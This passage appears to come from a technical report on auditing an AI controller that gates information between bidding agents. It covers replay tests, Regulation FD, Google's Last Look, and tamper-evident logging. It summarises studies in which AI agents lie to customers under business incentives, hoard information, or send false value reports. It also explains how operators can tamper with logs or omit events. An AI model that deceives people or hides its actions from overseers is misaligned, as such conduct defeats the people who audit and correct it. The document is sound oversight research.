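2. Make a copy in which Agents 2 and 3 exchange names everywhere, including in memory, file names and earlier messages.
3. Run both versions several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.
4. Compare what the controller sends to the recipient in each version.

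Suppose the auditor does this for the 80 tenders in which the report affected Agent 3's lot, and counts the report as delivered if it arrives in most of the runs. The controller delivers it under both names in 46 tenders and under neither in 8. In 24 tenders it delivers the report only when the recipient has Agent 2's name, and in 2 only when the recipient has Agent 3's. McNemar's test uses just the 26 tenders in which the name mattered:

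*z* = (24 − 2) / √(24 + 2) ≈ 4.3

The delivery rate is 87.5% under Agent 2's name and 60% under Agent 3's, so the name accounts for 27.5 of the 35 points. The other 7.5 must come from something else, perhaps the lots themselves. The controller assesses the recipient's need again in every run, so a biased assessment adds to the measured effect instead of hiding it.

The swap has to leave the recipient's position unchanged. If a confidentiality term names Agent 3's company, giving Agent 3's name to another bidder also applies the term to that bidder, and the test can't separate the effect of the name from that of the term. The auditor should leave out such tenders or rewrite the term to fit the swap. The controller may also recognise Agent 3 by its writing style or the warehouse it uses, in which case a test that changes only the name would understate the effect.

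The auditor also depends on the operator for the replay materials. The provider may have withdrawn the model version, and a dishonest operator could supply a less biased one. If the harness filters documents before the model reads them, the replay has to include the filter, because running the model alone would miss any bias the filter introduces. Even a faithful replay can only show how the controller tends to behave. It can't show why the controller left out a particular report.

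### An experiment with false labels on subagents

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, changed the labels on subagents without changing the models behind them. Each of their 1,890 tasks had an orchestrator and four subagents. Three subagents served the user, and the fourth had a private instruction to ignore risks, pursue an attack or seek authority. The orchestrator couldn't edit files itself, so every change went through a subagent it had authorised.

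The tasks were 30 scenarios, such as a disk-cleaning tool that deletes too much, each with 63 variants. Some variants hid the subagents' identities. Others showed the true model names or swapped the names of two subagents. The rest gave each subagent's tier (frontier or more efficient) or model family (the orchestrator's own or another), either truthfully or in reverse. Mao and colleagues tested eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, but did not run every model under all three harnesses. They obtained 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations of model and harness. The figures below are for the subagent with the risky instruction, across the eight orchestrators under the OpenCode harness.

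| Measured event | Label | True label | Altered label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator obtained the risky response | Family | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Orchestrator called the risky subagent first | Tier | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Orchestrator called the risky subagent first | Model | 21.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky subagent received work | Family | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Risky subagent received work | Model | 64.2% | 79.1% |
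| Risky response governed what the system did | Family | 18.1% | 25.3% |

Reversing the tier labels changed which subagents the orchestrator consulted, but the average number consulted stayed at 2.58. When the four subagents came from different families, the one from the orchestrator's own family received a share of the tasks about 20 percentage points above an even split.

The study examined which subagents an orchestrator consults and trusts, but did not measure what information each one received. It is still relevant to comparing agents because the labels affected which agents got the work. An auditor who compared only subagents with the same role would have missed that effect.

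Software extracted the order of calls from the traces, but a language model judged who received work and whose response prevailed. On a sample of 96 runs, its scores agreed fairly well with those of human experts. A more serious problem is that the paper's example pairs don't isolate the label's effect, because the set of models behind the subagents changes along with the label. The averages have the same problem if true and altered labels came with different mixes of models.

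Mao and colleagues also tested hiding the labels with one orchestrator, MiniMax M3. This improved 20 of 24 safety and performance scores across the three harnesses, but the score for harm at the end of the task got slightly worse in two. Certifying that the labels were true made that score worse in all three. A market operator could likewise hide the bidders' names from the controller, as long as the controller doesn't need them to apply a confidentiality term.

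### Regulation FD

US securities law has dealt with a similar problem since October 2000, when Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") took effect. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained in the adopting release, *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), that companies were giving important nonpublic information, such as early warnings about earnings, to analysts or large investors before the public. The recipients could then profit or avoid losses at the expense of everyone else. The SEC was also concerned that managers could use information to win favour, and cited reports of companies that shut critical analysts out of calls and meetings. A controller could similarly reward compliant agents by giving them information.

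The current text, in eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, applies when a company gives material nonpublic information about itself to brokers, investment advisers, funds or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. The company must then make the information public, simultaneously if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was not. A disclosure is intentional if the person making it knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and nonpublic. "Promptly" means within 24 hours or by the next opening of the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. This period begins once a senior official has found out about the disclosure and either recognises that the information is material and nonpublic or recklessly fails to recognise it. For example, a company that discovers an unintentional disclosure after trading ends on Friday has until Monday's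 opening.

A 24-hour limit would be useless in a tender that closes in two hours. A comparable rule would require the controller to send the report to every bidder in the same position as soon as someone notices the omission, and to extend the deadline if those bidders no longer have time to use it. To check compliance, an auditor needs to know when the operator's staff learned of the omission, so the log should include alerts and complaints from bidders.

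Regulation FD exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust or confidence, such as its lawyers and accountants, and to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. According to the SEC, companies have legitimate reasons to share information with such people, and insider trading law applies if they misuse it for trading. The exemption therefore relies on a restriction on use as well as on secrecy. A promise not to repeat a report could justify showing it early to an agent that checks documents and never bids, but not to Agent 1, which would still bid with that knowledge.

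Critics of the proposal warned that companies would stop talking to outsiders rather than risk a violation. The SEC responded by narrowing the rule, for example by excluding ordinary communications with customers and suppliers. A rule that only requires equal treatment of agents creates the same danger, because a controller can comply by telling them all nothing. Such a rule also needs to be paired with "must" rules.

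### Last Look

In Google's advertising business, the operator's own bidder had information that other bidders lacked. Google runs DFP, an ad server that websites use to choose which ads to show, and AdX, an exchange that competes with other exchanges to fill the space. In header bidding, a web page collects bids from several exchanges before it contacts the ad server. Under an arrangement known as Last Look, AdX received the best of those bids before making its own offer, while the other exchanges had to bid without access to AdX's price.

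Suppose the best outside bid is $2.00 and a buyer on AdX would pay up to $3.00. Without seeing the outside bid, AdX might have to offer $2.40 to be reasonably sure of winning, but with Last Look it can offer $2.01.

In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and illegally tied AdX to DFP. Her remedies opinion, unsealed on 16 September 2026, prohibits Last Look for all indirect ad sales, according to the National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reported that the changes are to last six years under a monitor and that Google plans to appeal the ruling on its publisher tool.

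An auditor should accept timing as a reason for unequal treatment only if the operator didn't create the timing difference to favour its own bidder. An operator in this situation could argue that its exchange was in a different position because it bid last, but the operator designed that sequence, so timing can raise the same objection as need.

The remedies also require Google to supply a data file for each ad, with the candidate prices, any adjustments and the reason the winner was chosen, and they let publishers obtain AdX's losing bids. These records would let an auditor look for a bidder that keeps offering one cent more than its best rival, which suggests that it knew the rival's bid. The auditor has to compare the original offers, not the prices paid, because the winner of a second-price auction pays roughly the second-highest bid even if it saw no other bids. To prove that AdX saw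 a rival's bid, an auditor would need a record of what information each exchange received before it made its offer.

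## Whether restriction follows the controller's own outcomes

A mistake or favouritism towards Agent 1 could explain why Agent 3 received fewer of the reports on its own lots than Agent 2 did. If it was favouritism, the omissions should occur where the operator had something to gain. To check this, the auditor needs an outcome record that shows what each agent and the controller or its operator gained or lost.

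### What the outcome record holds

These are invented entries for one large tender.

| Entry | Example | Who writes it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's objective | "Complete tenders on time and maximise the operator's margin" | Harness, before the run |
| Operator's expected margin | 15 if Agent 3 has the report, 18 if it doesn't | Fixed formula, when the report arrives |
| Operator's actual margin | 14 | Operator's accounts, after the sale |
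| Each agent's profit | Agent 2: 0; Agent 3: −4 | Each agent's company, after the sale |

The objective includes any reward that the operator used to train the controller, because a trained controller may pursue a goal that is not in its instructions. The operator's gains include Agent 1's margin, commissions, fees and the profits of companies it partly owns. Some gains come later. For example, if Agent 3's company leaves the market after a run of losses, Agent 1 has one fewer rival in every later tender. The operator and the auditor should therefore agree in advance on how long to keep counting gains. The record also has to cover tenders in which the controller withheld nothing, so that the auditor can compare them with those in which it withheld information.

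The expected margin is better evidence of motive than the actual one. When the controller decided, withholding the report was expected to gain the operator 3. The operator then earned only 14, perhaps because Agent 2 made an unusually good offer, but the controller could not have had that information.

It is safer for the harness to calculate the estimate with a formula fixed in advance than to ask the controller, which might produce a convenient number if it favours Agent 1. The formula uses the tender's value, the number of bidders and past results, as long as the controller had all of these at the time. The controller may never have made such a calculation, so the estimate only shows that the operator had something to gain.

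Agents sometimes share less when they expect sharing to reduce their gains. In the market experiment of *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), agents that traded on private information were most guarded in the first round and more open in the last, when telling the truth could no longer reduce their profits. Instructing agents to act strategically made little difference, adding less than one word to the measure of hoarded information.

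### Three measures of association

Suppose the operator earned these margins in the 80 tenders in which the report affected Agent 3's lot.

| Tender size | Report to Agent 3 | Tenders | Operator's mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Withheld | 24 | 16 |
| Large | Delivered | 12 | 15 |
| Small | Withheld | 8 | 8 |
| Small | Delivered | 36 | 7 |
| All | Withheld | 32 | 14 |
| All | Delivered | 48 | 9 |

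The simplest measure is the difference in means, 14 − 9 = 5. If margins in tenders of the same size have a standard deviation of 6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 8, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, large tenders make up 24 of the 32 tenders with a missing report and only 12 of the other 48, and they earn the operator more whatever the controller does. A regression with controls allows for this. Let *Y* be the operator's margin, *X* be 1 if the controller withheld the report and 0 if it didn't, and *S* be 1 for a large tender and 0 for a small one. The auditor looks for the numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit

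*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *cS*

Here *a* = 7, *b* = 1 and *c* = 8. Tender size therefore accounts for 4 of the 5 points, leaving only 1 for withholding. The confidence interval for *b* runs from about −2 to 4, so the operator may have gained nothing. The auditor can add other controls, such as the number of bidders or the severity of the fault, but each one makes the estimate of *b* less certain if it is strongly correlated with withholding.

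This regression compares averages, so it can miss other patterns. For example, a controller might withhold reports in tenders with very high or very low margins and deliver them in the rest, which could leave the averages equal. Conditional mutual information also detects such patterns. It measures how much the auditor learns about the payoff from knowing whether the controller withheld the report, if the auditor already knows the size of the tender:

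*I*(*X*; *Y* | *S*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*, *s*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y* | *s*) / ( *p*(*x* | *s*) *p*(*y* | *s*) ) ]

The conditional mutual information, measured in bits, is zero if payoffs within each tender size have the same distribution with and without withholding. Suppose the auditor counts a margin above 10 as high. In large tenders, the margin was high in 20 of the 24 with a missing report and 10 of the 12 others, or 83% of each group. In small tenders, it was high in 2 of the 8 with a missing report and 9 of the 36 others, or 25% of each group. The conditional mutual information is therefore zero. An auditor who ignored size would find high margins in 69% of the tenders with a missing report and 40% of the others, and calculate mutual information of 0.06 bits.

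This measure has no sign, so it can't show whether the operator gained or lost. It also needs a lot of data. With 80 tenders and no real relationship, it still averages about 0.02 bits if margins are grouped as high or low, and roughly 0.16 bits if they are grouped into ten bands. To allow for this, the auditor can shuffle the labels "withheld" and "delivered" many times among tenders of the same size and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high as the real one.

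### Tender size as a nuisance or a motive

The controller withheld the report in 24 of the 36 large tenders (67%) but only 8 of the 44 small ones (18%), even though the regression seems to clear the operator. A difference this large would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 audits.

Two explanations, one of them innocent, would produce the same table. Large tenders might come with hundreds of documents, so the controller overlooks more of them. Size would then be a confounder, raising both the number of omissions and the margin, and the auditor would be right to control for it. But the controller might instead withhold more reports in large tenders because the operator has more to gain there. Size would then be part of the motive, and controlling for it would remove the pattern the auditor is looking for.

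Other comparisons might settle this, though more controls won't. Across all 200 tenders, the controller failed to send Agent 2 only 4 of the reports on its lots. If 36 of Agent 2's affected lots were also in large tenders, the controller missed at most 11% of those, so the number of documents can't explain a miss rate of 67% for Agent 3. The auditor can also look at large tenders that Agent 1 had no chance of winning, for instance because its lot didn't meet the buyer's specification. These have just as many documents, but the operator gains nothing from a mistake by Agent 3. If Agent 3 nearly always received its reports in these tenders, the operator's gain becomes a more likely explanation.

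The auditor should report both results. The regression estimates whether withholding benefited the controller among tenders of the same size, while the rates of 67% and 18% show whether the controller withheld more often when more was at stake.

### When less information helps the group

A strong association between withholding and the operator's income doesn't establish manipulation, because a cooperative controller also gains when the group does. For example, in Ilami and Heydari's experiment, ten identical agents played 20 rounds of a game. By default, each agent saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. A manager could add links, each letting one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. Ilami and Heydari placed the links at random and varied their number from 0 to 90, which was enough for every agent to observe every other.

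The study covered 1,080 episodes across six games, with 12 runs per condition. These included smaller tests of how the arrangement and timing of links mattered. All the agents used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. Welfare is the group's total score, with later rounds counting slightly less.

| Game | Choice in each round | Welfare, no links | Welfare, 90 links | Rank correlation of welfare with links |
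|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Take a known reward or pay to try an unknown one | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
| Sum guessing | Pick numbers that should add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Stag hunt | Take a safe reward or a larger one that requires everyone | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 |
| Public goods | Keep tokens or put them in a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Threshold public goods | The same, but the pool pays only above a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
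| Congestion | Go to a bar that is pleasant only when uncrowded, or stay home | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

All the correlations except the one for the stag hunt were statistically significant. In the public goods game, each token contributed returned 5 tokens to the group but only half a token to its contributor. Agents that saw others contribute little cut their own contributions. In a regression on the logs, an agent's next contribution rose by 0.38 tokens for each extra token that the agents it observed had given on average, controlling for its own last contribution and those of agents it couldn't see. An auditor could use a similar regression to check whether a delivered document affected what its recipient did.

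If the manager's operator earned 1% of the group's welfare in this game, it would earn about 93 with no links and 55 with all of them. All three measures would show a connection between withholding and the operator's income, but withholding would also make the group far better off.

Welfare did not always fall as information increased, even where the two were negatively correlated overall. In the threshold game, welfare fell to 3,057 at 40 links, recovered to 3,572 at 70 and then dropped to its minimum at 90. Welfare also depended on how the links were arranged. In the free-riding and congestion games, splitting the agents into two clusters joined by a narrow bridge reduced welfare by 13% to 33% compared with the best arrangement of the same number of links. An auditor therefore can't work out the effect of one omission from the total amount of information the controller withheld.

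Ilami and Heydari acknowledge that their results come from one model and include only one congestion game. With three games on each side, the test comparing the two groups could not have given a one-sided *p*-value below 0.05. They also adjusted the games in pilot runs until information had room to affect welfare, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other settings. The experiment shows that restriction can help agents, but its main limit for an audit of gating is that the manager aimed only at the group's welfare and had no interest of its own.

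*Who Should Know What?* tested ten newer models as agents that each pursued their own gains. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, agents saw either only the ranking of the others' values and costs or the exact figures. Showing them the exact figures lowered total gains from 95% to 64% of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7. A similar change in a trading game lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 98% to 91% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. An operator therefore can't justify a restriction by citing results from a different model.

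### When self-serving omissions fail

A manipulative controller may also gain nothing from its omissions. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark of 112 simulated customer-service cases. In 64 of them, the customer is in the right, for example because the company owes a refund to the customer's card. Each model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to, and only the cases it gets right count. The model then talks to a simulated customer, either without a conflicting incentive or with a private business objective that favours the company but does not mention lying.

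None of the 16 models with reported results made false claims in more than 2.1% of cases without the incentive. With it, 18 models made false claims in about 24% to 25% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lied in more than half of the cases. The cases were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that the incentive caused most of the false claims.

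Whether a lie succeeded depended mainly on how much the customer trusted the agent at the start. Among 11 models that lied often enough to compare, the rate of false claims stayed near 38% at every level of trust, but the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. Lies therefore succeeded in roughly 7% of all cases with distrustful customers and 22% with trusting ones. An auditor who looked only at the company's gains would underestimate how often agents lied to distrustful customers.

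KnownLieBench counts false statements, so it doesn't count an agent that keeps quiet about a refund without saying anything untrue. However, in 67% of the cases where an agent lied under the incentive, it also never mentioned what the company owed. That figure covers the 15 models with stored conversations.

Withholding information can also fail because the other side expects it. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) describes a classic result from 1981: if a sender can withhold facts but not falsify them, scepticism toward silence forces it to reveal everything. A bidder that assumes the worst whenever no inspection report arrives would have its own lot checked, so the controller would gain little by hiding the report. This scepticism protects Agent 3 only if it knows that the controller probably has a report.

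An information advantage can prevent a deal instead of improving it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a supplier agent bargained with a purchaser agent in two price settings. When the supplier knew only that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, the two almost never reached a deal in one of the settings. When it also knew the purchaser's maximum price, it captured up to 68% of the available surplus. With three runs per condition, these figures are only indicative.

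### What the restricted agents gained or lost

The operator's outcomes alone therefore can't separate cooperative from manipulative restriction. The auditor also needs to know how the agents fared without the information.

Suppose Agent 3's mean profit in large tenders was 5 with the report and −3 without it, and in small tenders 2 and −1. Agent 3 earned 8 less without the report in large tenders and 3 less in small ones, while the operator did better by only about 1 in each. If Agent 3 had earned as much without the reports, they would probably have been of little use to it. Bidders have good reason not to disclose their profits to the operator, so each company should give its figures directly to the auditor.

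The agents' total gain is not an adequate substitute, because one agent can gain exactly what another loses. Huang and colleagues simulated two exploration drones that visited cells on a map worth between −1 and 2 points. A relay drone saw the true values and reported cell values to the other drone, which chose first. The relay drone was instructed to maximise the team's score first and its own second. In the first round of one trial, it reported a cell worth 2 as worth 0 and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. The other drone took the cell worth 1, and the relay drone took the one worth 2. The team scored 3, the highest possible total, so its score did not reveal the false reports.

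Over eight trials, 72 of the relay drone's 128 reports (56%) were false. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the drone's mixed incentives and its monopoly on information. But they don't describe a comparison in which the drone had no score of its own, so some of the false reports may have been errors. The experiment also counted only altered values and did not count omissions.

Agents can also withhold information without gaining anything. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent lost and gained nothing by sending a piece, and all the agents had instructions to maximise total revenue. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. Agents running on OpenAI's o3 completed 95% of the maximum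 number of tasks when software answered every request, but only 15% when software made the requests and the agents decided whether to answer.

In their private notes, some o3 agents treated the exchange as a negotiation and called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues conclude that several models actively withheld information. This may be too strong for o3-mini, because the flood of requests may have overwhelmed it. It completed 50% of the maximum when it ran both sides itself but only 17% with automated requests. If a controller behaved like o3, its withholding would have no association with its own payoff, but the other agents would still lose. Under the definition used for gating, that restriction is harmful but not manipulative.

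### Randomised disclosure

Withholding might not have caused Agent 3's lower profits. If the controller mostly withheld reports on the worst faults, Agent 3 would have done badly in those tenders anyway. Randomised disclosure, as in Ilami and Heydari's random links, avoids this problem because chance, not the controller, decides who receives an item.

The least harmful version overrides some of the controller's omissions. Suppose the rules allow the controller to send inspection photographs but do not require it to, and it withholds 80 sets from Agent 3. After each decision to withhold, the harness randomly chooses whether to send the photographs anyway. It sends 40 sets and leaves the other 40 withheld. No agent receives less information than it would have without the test. The difference in Agent 3's average profit between the two groups estimates what the photographs were worth to it when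 the controller withheld them. The same comparison of the operator's profits estimates how much the operator gained from the omissions.

The override should apply only to the controller's discretionary choices. It should exclude confidential or quarantined items, and items that an agent must receive, because the harness should send all of those.

Detecting a small effect requires many tenders. If profits have a standard deviation of 6, a test with 40 tenders in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.8. Detecting a difference of 1 with the same probability would require about 565 tenders in each group. A large loss to Agent 3 is therefore much easier to establish than a small gain to the operator. The auditor also has to measure every bidder's results, because the agents affect one another. If Agent 3 receives the photographs, for example, Agent 2 faces a better-informed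 rival.

Experiments in live markets also need consent and limits. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field study of a sales agent, randomised which agent each customer dealt with, not what the agent disclosed, but its safeguards would suit a tender too. Website owners agreed to the randomisation in writing, and human auditors reviewed conversations without knowing which group each one came from. The researchers paused an agent on a site if, for example, complaints rose above three times their earlier level. A tender operator could stop the test if one bidder's losses passed a fixed limit.

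The controller must not learn which omissions the harness overrode, because it could change its behaviour in response. Even a perfect test of this kind measures only what the withheld items were worth to each party, not why the controller withheld them.

### Changing the incentive

To investigate the motive, the auditor can replay stored decisions with the same documents and agents but change what the operator stands to gain, for example by removing the instruction to maximise the operator's margin. If the controller now sends Agent 3 the reports it withheld before, the instruction caused it to withhold them.

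KnownLieBench uses this design, and other experiments support it. *DecepEval* (2026) found more deception with an added incentive than under neutral conditions in all three of its tasks, and its examples suggest that such deception need not involve invented facts. Yadav and colleagues instead rewarded sharing, paying agents a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece of information they sent. With the bonus, o3 agents completed nearly three times as many tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 agents completed 5% fewer. The bonus may also have made it clearer to the agents what to do, since a three-step instruction to request, send and submit raised o3's output by 83% without a bonus.

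The auditor should vary the controller's instructions one step at a time. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) compares three versions of the instructions for a simulated trading agent. The first describes only the agent's role. The second adds an objective, to preserve the gains on a position, and circumstances that could motivate concealment. The third adds orders to present the trade as the result of public analysis and not to mention where the information came from. For a tender, the equivalent versions would be a controller with no stated interest, one told to maximise the operator's margin, and one told to keep defect reports from rivals. If the controller withholds reports only in the third version, it is following an order, and the auditor should find out who wrote that order.

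None of these experiments tested a controller that silently left items out of other agents' briefings for its operator's benefit. The closest evidence concerns false claims and altered values, so its rates can't serve as estimates for gating.

Changing the instructions also does not remove an incentive that comes from elsewhere. The controller may have learned to favor Agent 1 in training, or the operator may have built that preference into the software that ranks documents. If the controller withholds the same reports with and without the sentence about margins, the auditor has ruled out only that sentence as the cause.

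## What tamper-evident logs prove and what selective logging hides

All of these comparisons depend on logs, which the operator's own harness usually writes. An operator that has favoured Agent 1 could therefore try to hide it by tampering with the logs. Agent software often makes this easy. Pirch and colleagues tampered with the log files of three of the four agents they attacked.

### Four faults in a log

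Suppose defect report 419 concerns lot 3, which Agent 3 is offering. The log could misrepresent this in four ways.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Changed entry | The operator edits "affects lot 3" to "affects lot 2" |
| Deleted entry | The operator removes the entry a week after the tender |
| Unwritten event | The harness never records that the report arrived |
| Conflicting copies | One auditor gets a log with the entry, another gets a log without it |

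A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them. It is complete if it contains every relevant event. If the harness never writes a relevant event, the log is incomplete but still has integrity. According to Zhao, auditors of company accounts similarly distinguish between whether the recorded events happened and whether the books record every event.

Selective logging records some events and omits others, so that the log is true but misleading. Most methods for protecting logs address other faults by making the log tamper-evident, which means an auditor can detect later changes.

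### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

A hash chain links each entry to the one before it. If *eⱼ* is entry *j* and *H* is a hash function, the harness stores the following value with the entry:

*hⱼ* = *H*(*hⱼ₋₁*, *eⱼ*)

Suppose the log has 600 entries, one for each agent in each of the 200 tenders. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the stored one, and an auditor who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. But an operator that holds the whole log can recompute the 561 hashes from entry 40 onwards in a fraction of a second and give the auditor a consistent chain that includes the edited entry. A digital signature shows which key signed an entry, so outsiders can't forge entries, but the operator holds the key and can sign the new version.

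The auditor therefore needs an outside checkpoint. At the end of each tender, the harness sends the latest hash to someone the operator doesn't control, such as the auditor or a bidder. Once a bidder holds *h₆₀₀*, the operator can't find a different set of entries that leads to the same hash. The checkpoint also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end of the log. The chain alone can't reveal this, because a shortened chain is still consistent. However, a checkpoint protects only the entries that precede it. If the harness records the report at 09:31 and the next checkpoint is at noon, the operator has about two and a half hours to rewrite the entry.

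Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a scheme for a machine that can contact a trusted one only occasionally:

1. The two machines share a secret starting key, *A₀*.
2. For entry *j*, the logging machine uses the current key *Aⱼ* to compute an authentication code over the chain's latest hash.
3. It then computes the next key, *Aⱼ₊₁* = *H*(*Aⱼ*), and erases *Aⱼ*.

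The trusted machine has *A₀*, so it can compute every key and check every code. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds only *A₅₀₁* and can't run the hash function backwards to get the earlier keys. The intruder can delete old entries but can't forge replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the gap at the next contact. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can only reveal a deletion. Preventing one takes hardware that can't erase what it has written, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout.

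The scheme doesn't protect anything the machine writes after the takeover. In a mailing-list message that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey repeated that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". In an audit of gating, the suspect is the operator, which has controlled the machine since before the first entry. The operator can keep a copy of *A₀* and decide what the harness records.

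### Merkle trees and conflicting copies

Checking a hash chain takes time because the auditor needs every entry. A Merkle tree shortens the work. The operator hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is one of 1,024, the operator supplies ten other hashes. The auditor combines them with the entry and checks that the result matches the root.

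Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a tree to let auditors challenge a log keeper they don't trust. The keeper has to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the versions the auditors saw earlier. In benchmarks, the system handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits per second. Crosby and Wallach assume that the clients submitting events are trustworthy. In an agent system the client is the harness, which belongs to the operator, so an audit of gating can't rely on that assumption.

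An operator can also keep conflicting versions of a tamper-evident log. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to identify websites, uses Merkle trees to prove that its logs only grow. RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* warns that the operator of a misbehaving log can still show different clients inconsistent versions of it, and leaves the remedy outside its scope. Each version can have a valid tree and valid signatures. Auditors can detect the conflict by comparing the roots they received, and if the operator signed both versions, it can't easily deny having produced them. Publishing each root where everyone sees the same value makes this comparison unnecessary.

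| Method | Changed entry | Deleted entry | Conflicting copies | Unwritten event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that the operator can rebuild | Only if the operator is careless | Only if the operator is careless | No | No |
| Chain or tree with a private outside checkpoint | Yes, for entries before the checkpoint | Yes, for entries before the checkpoint | Only if auditors compare checkpoints | No |
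| Chain or tree with a public checkpoint | Yes, for entries before the checkpoint | Yes, for entries before the checkpoint | Yes | No |

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine these methods in a recorder for agents. Each event has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources the agent used, the software versions, and who delegated the task. The recorder links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for each batch (100 events in the main tests). It then links each batch to the previous one and publishes the resulting hash on a blockchain. Publication is meant for disputes between companies that haven't agreed on whose server to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a cheaper method may be better for companies that have agreed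 on an auditor or a timestamping service.

They tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions and measured how often each version of the recorder detected it.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle tree | With published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
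| Present a conflicting history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed tampering with the final event, one position in ten, because no later entry depended on it. The full recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They did not compare the recorder with a signed or timestamped log without a blockchain, so the results don't show that a blockchain is necessary.

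None of the attacks involved failing to record an event. The design explicitly excludes completeness as a goal, so the recorder guarantees the integrity of the events that reach it but not that every event does. A missing batch breaks the link to the next one, but an event suppressed within a batch leaves no trace in the log. An operator can also delay publication to gain more time to rewrite the log, unless someone outside monitors the schedule.

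Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the component that carries out tool calls in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. That would make it harder for an operator to switch off the recording. They haven't built this version, and they acknowledge that a stolen hardware key or a channel outside the protected part could still defeat the safeguard.

The recorder can also miss gating because it writes an event only when an agent takes a step, such as calling a tool or delegating a task. If the controller sends Agent 3 nothing, there is no step to record. The sources field lists only what the agent used, so it would omit a defect report that a search returned and the harness discarded.

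Draft standards have similar gaps. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao notes that its minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum and pass every integrity check without showing which agent received a report.

### Why a verified log can still be incomplete

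Zhao proves that no signature or checkpoint on the operator's own entries can establish that the log is complete. In the proof, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it, and it writes its own records and may sign them. This party may omit an action but never records one it didn't take. Independent writers are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them.

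The proof relies on the lemma that a sound decision rule must return "undecidable" if two histories leave identical records and the claim is true in only one. Suppose the operator claims that the controller delivered every defect report to the agents it concerned. In one history, the controller received 48 reports on Agent 3's lots and delivered them all. In the other, it received 80 but delivered only the same 48, and the harness never recorded the remaining 32. The operator's log lists the same 48 arrivals and 48 deliveries in both.

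Zhao draws two relevant corollaries. Under the one on coverage, a sound rule can never return "supported" if it reads only records that would stay the same if the audited party committed one more violation and didn't log it. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, another history has the same records but one extra, unlogged violation, so the lemma applies.

The corollary on integrity and completeness covers the case where signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints protect the audited party's entries. An extra violation that goes unlogged changes none of those entries, so their hashes stay the same, every signature still verifies and the checkpoint still matches. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's signed log verifies and contains three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may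 have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Without another record, the verdict on that email is "undecidable".

Zhao also proves that contradicting a claim takes less evidence. One authentic entry showing that a report on lot 3 arrived and a complete record of what reached Agent 3 are enough, even if the rest of the log is missing.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that the audited party never invents anything. A dishonest operator could log deliveries that never happened. If it invented 28 deliveries to Agent 3, the log would show 76 of 80, or 95%, the same as for Agent 2. Such entries can pass the operator's own integrity checks, and Zhao cites a test in which a hash chain failed to flag a harness that falsified its log.

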